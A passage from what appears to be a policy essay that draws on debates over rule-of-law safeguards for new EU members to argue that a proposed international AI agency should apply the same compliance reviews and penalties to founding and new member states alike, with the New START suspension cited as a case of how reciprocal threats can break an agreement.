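Díez Sánchez (2026), in *Wider Always Meant Unequal*, replies that enlargement has always produced lasting inequalities between older and newer members, and that the EU's Court has endorsed some of them. This may answer the legal objection, but it gives a candidate little reason to welcome another inequality. The Dutch institute Clingendael, in *Challenge accepted* (2026), supports strong rule-of-law safeguards but doubts that limits on voting would work, and warns that they could make membership less attractive.

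Montenegro accepts tougher safeguards if the tests are objective and the EU agrees on them before entry. Its ambassador, Petar Marković, says the country already does better than some members on rule-of-law reform (Euronews' *Safeguards for new EU members need objective criteria, Montenegro's ambassador says* (2026)). If he is right, a review limited to newcomers would again miss some of the countries that most need it. Marta Kos, the EU's enlargement commissioner, says new members that respect the rules "will not even notice those safeguards" (European Western Balkans' *Safeguards against backsliding* (2026)). Old members that respect the rules wouldn't notice them either, which is a good argument for applying the safeguards to old members too.

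The EU has tools to keep countries compliant after they join. Its regulation on funds applies to every member, and members used it against a country that had belonged for 18 years. An AI agency could likewise put founders and newcomers through the same yearly review from the start. It might visit newcomers more often for the first two or three years, because it would know less about them, but the tests and penalties would be the same. Founders would find this easier to accept before the agency opened than after they had grown used to an exemption.

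Equal rules would still affect the United States and China less, because neither would depend on the agency for chips. The agency could suspend their votes and their access to other members' incident reports. Beyond that, each country could only threaten to stop complying if the other did, and carrying out that threat can destroy the agreement. When Russia suspended its part in the New START nuclear treaty in February 2023, the United States withheld its own data in response. Russia did not return, and inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired three years later.
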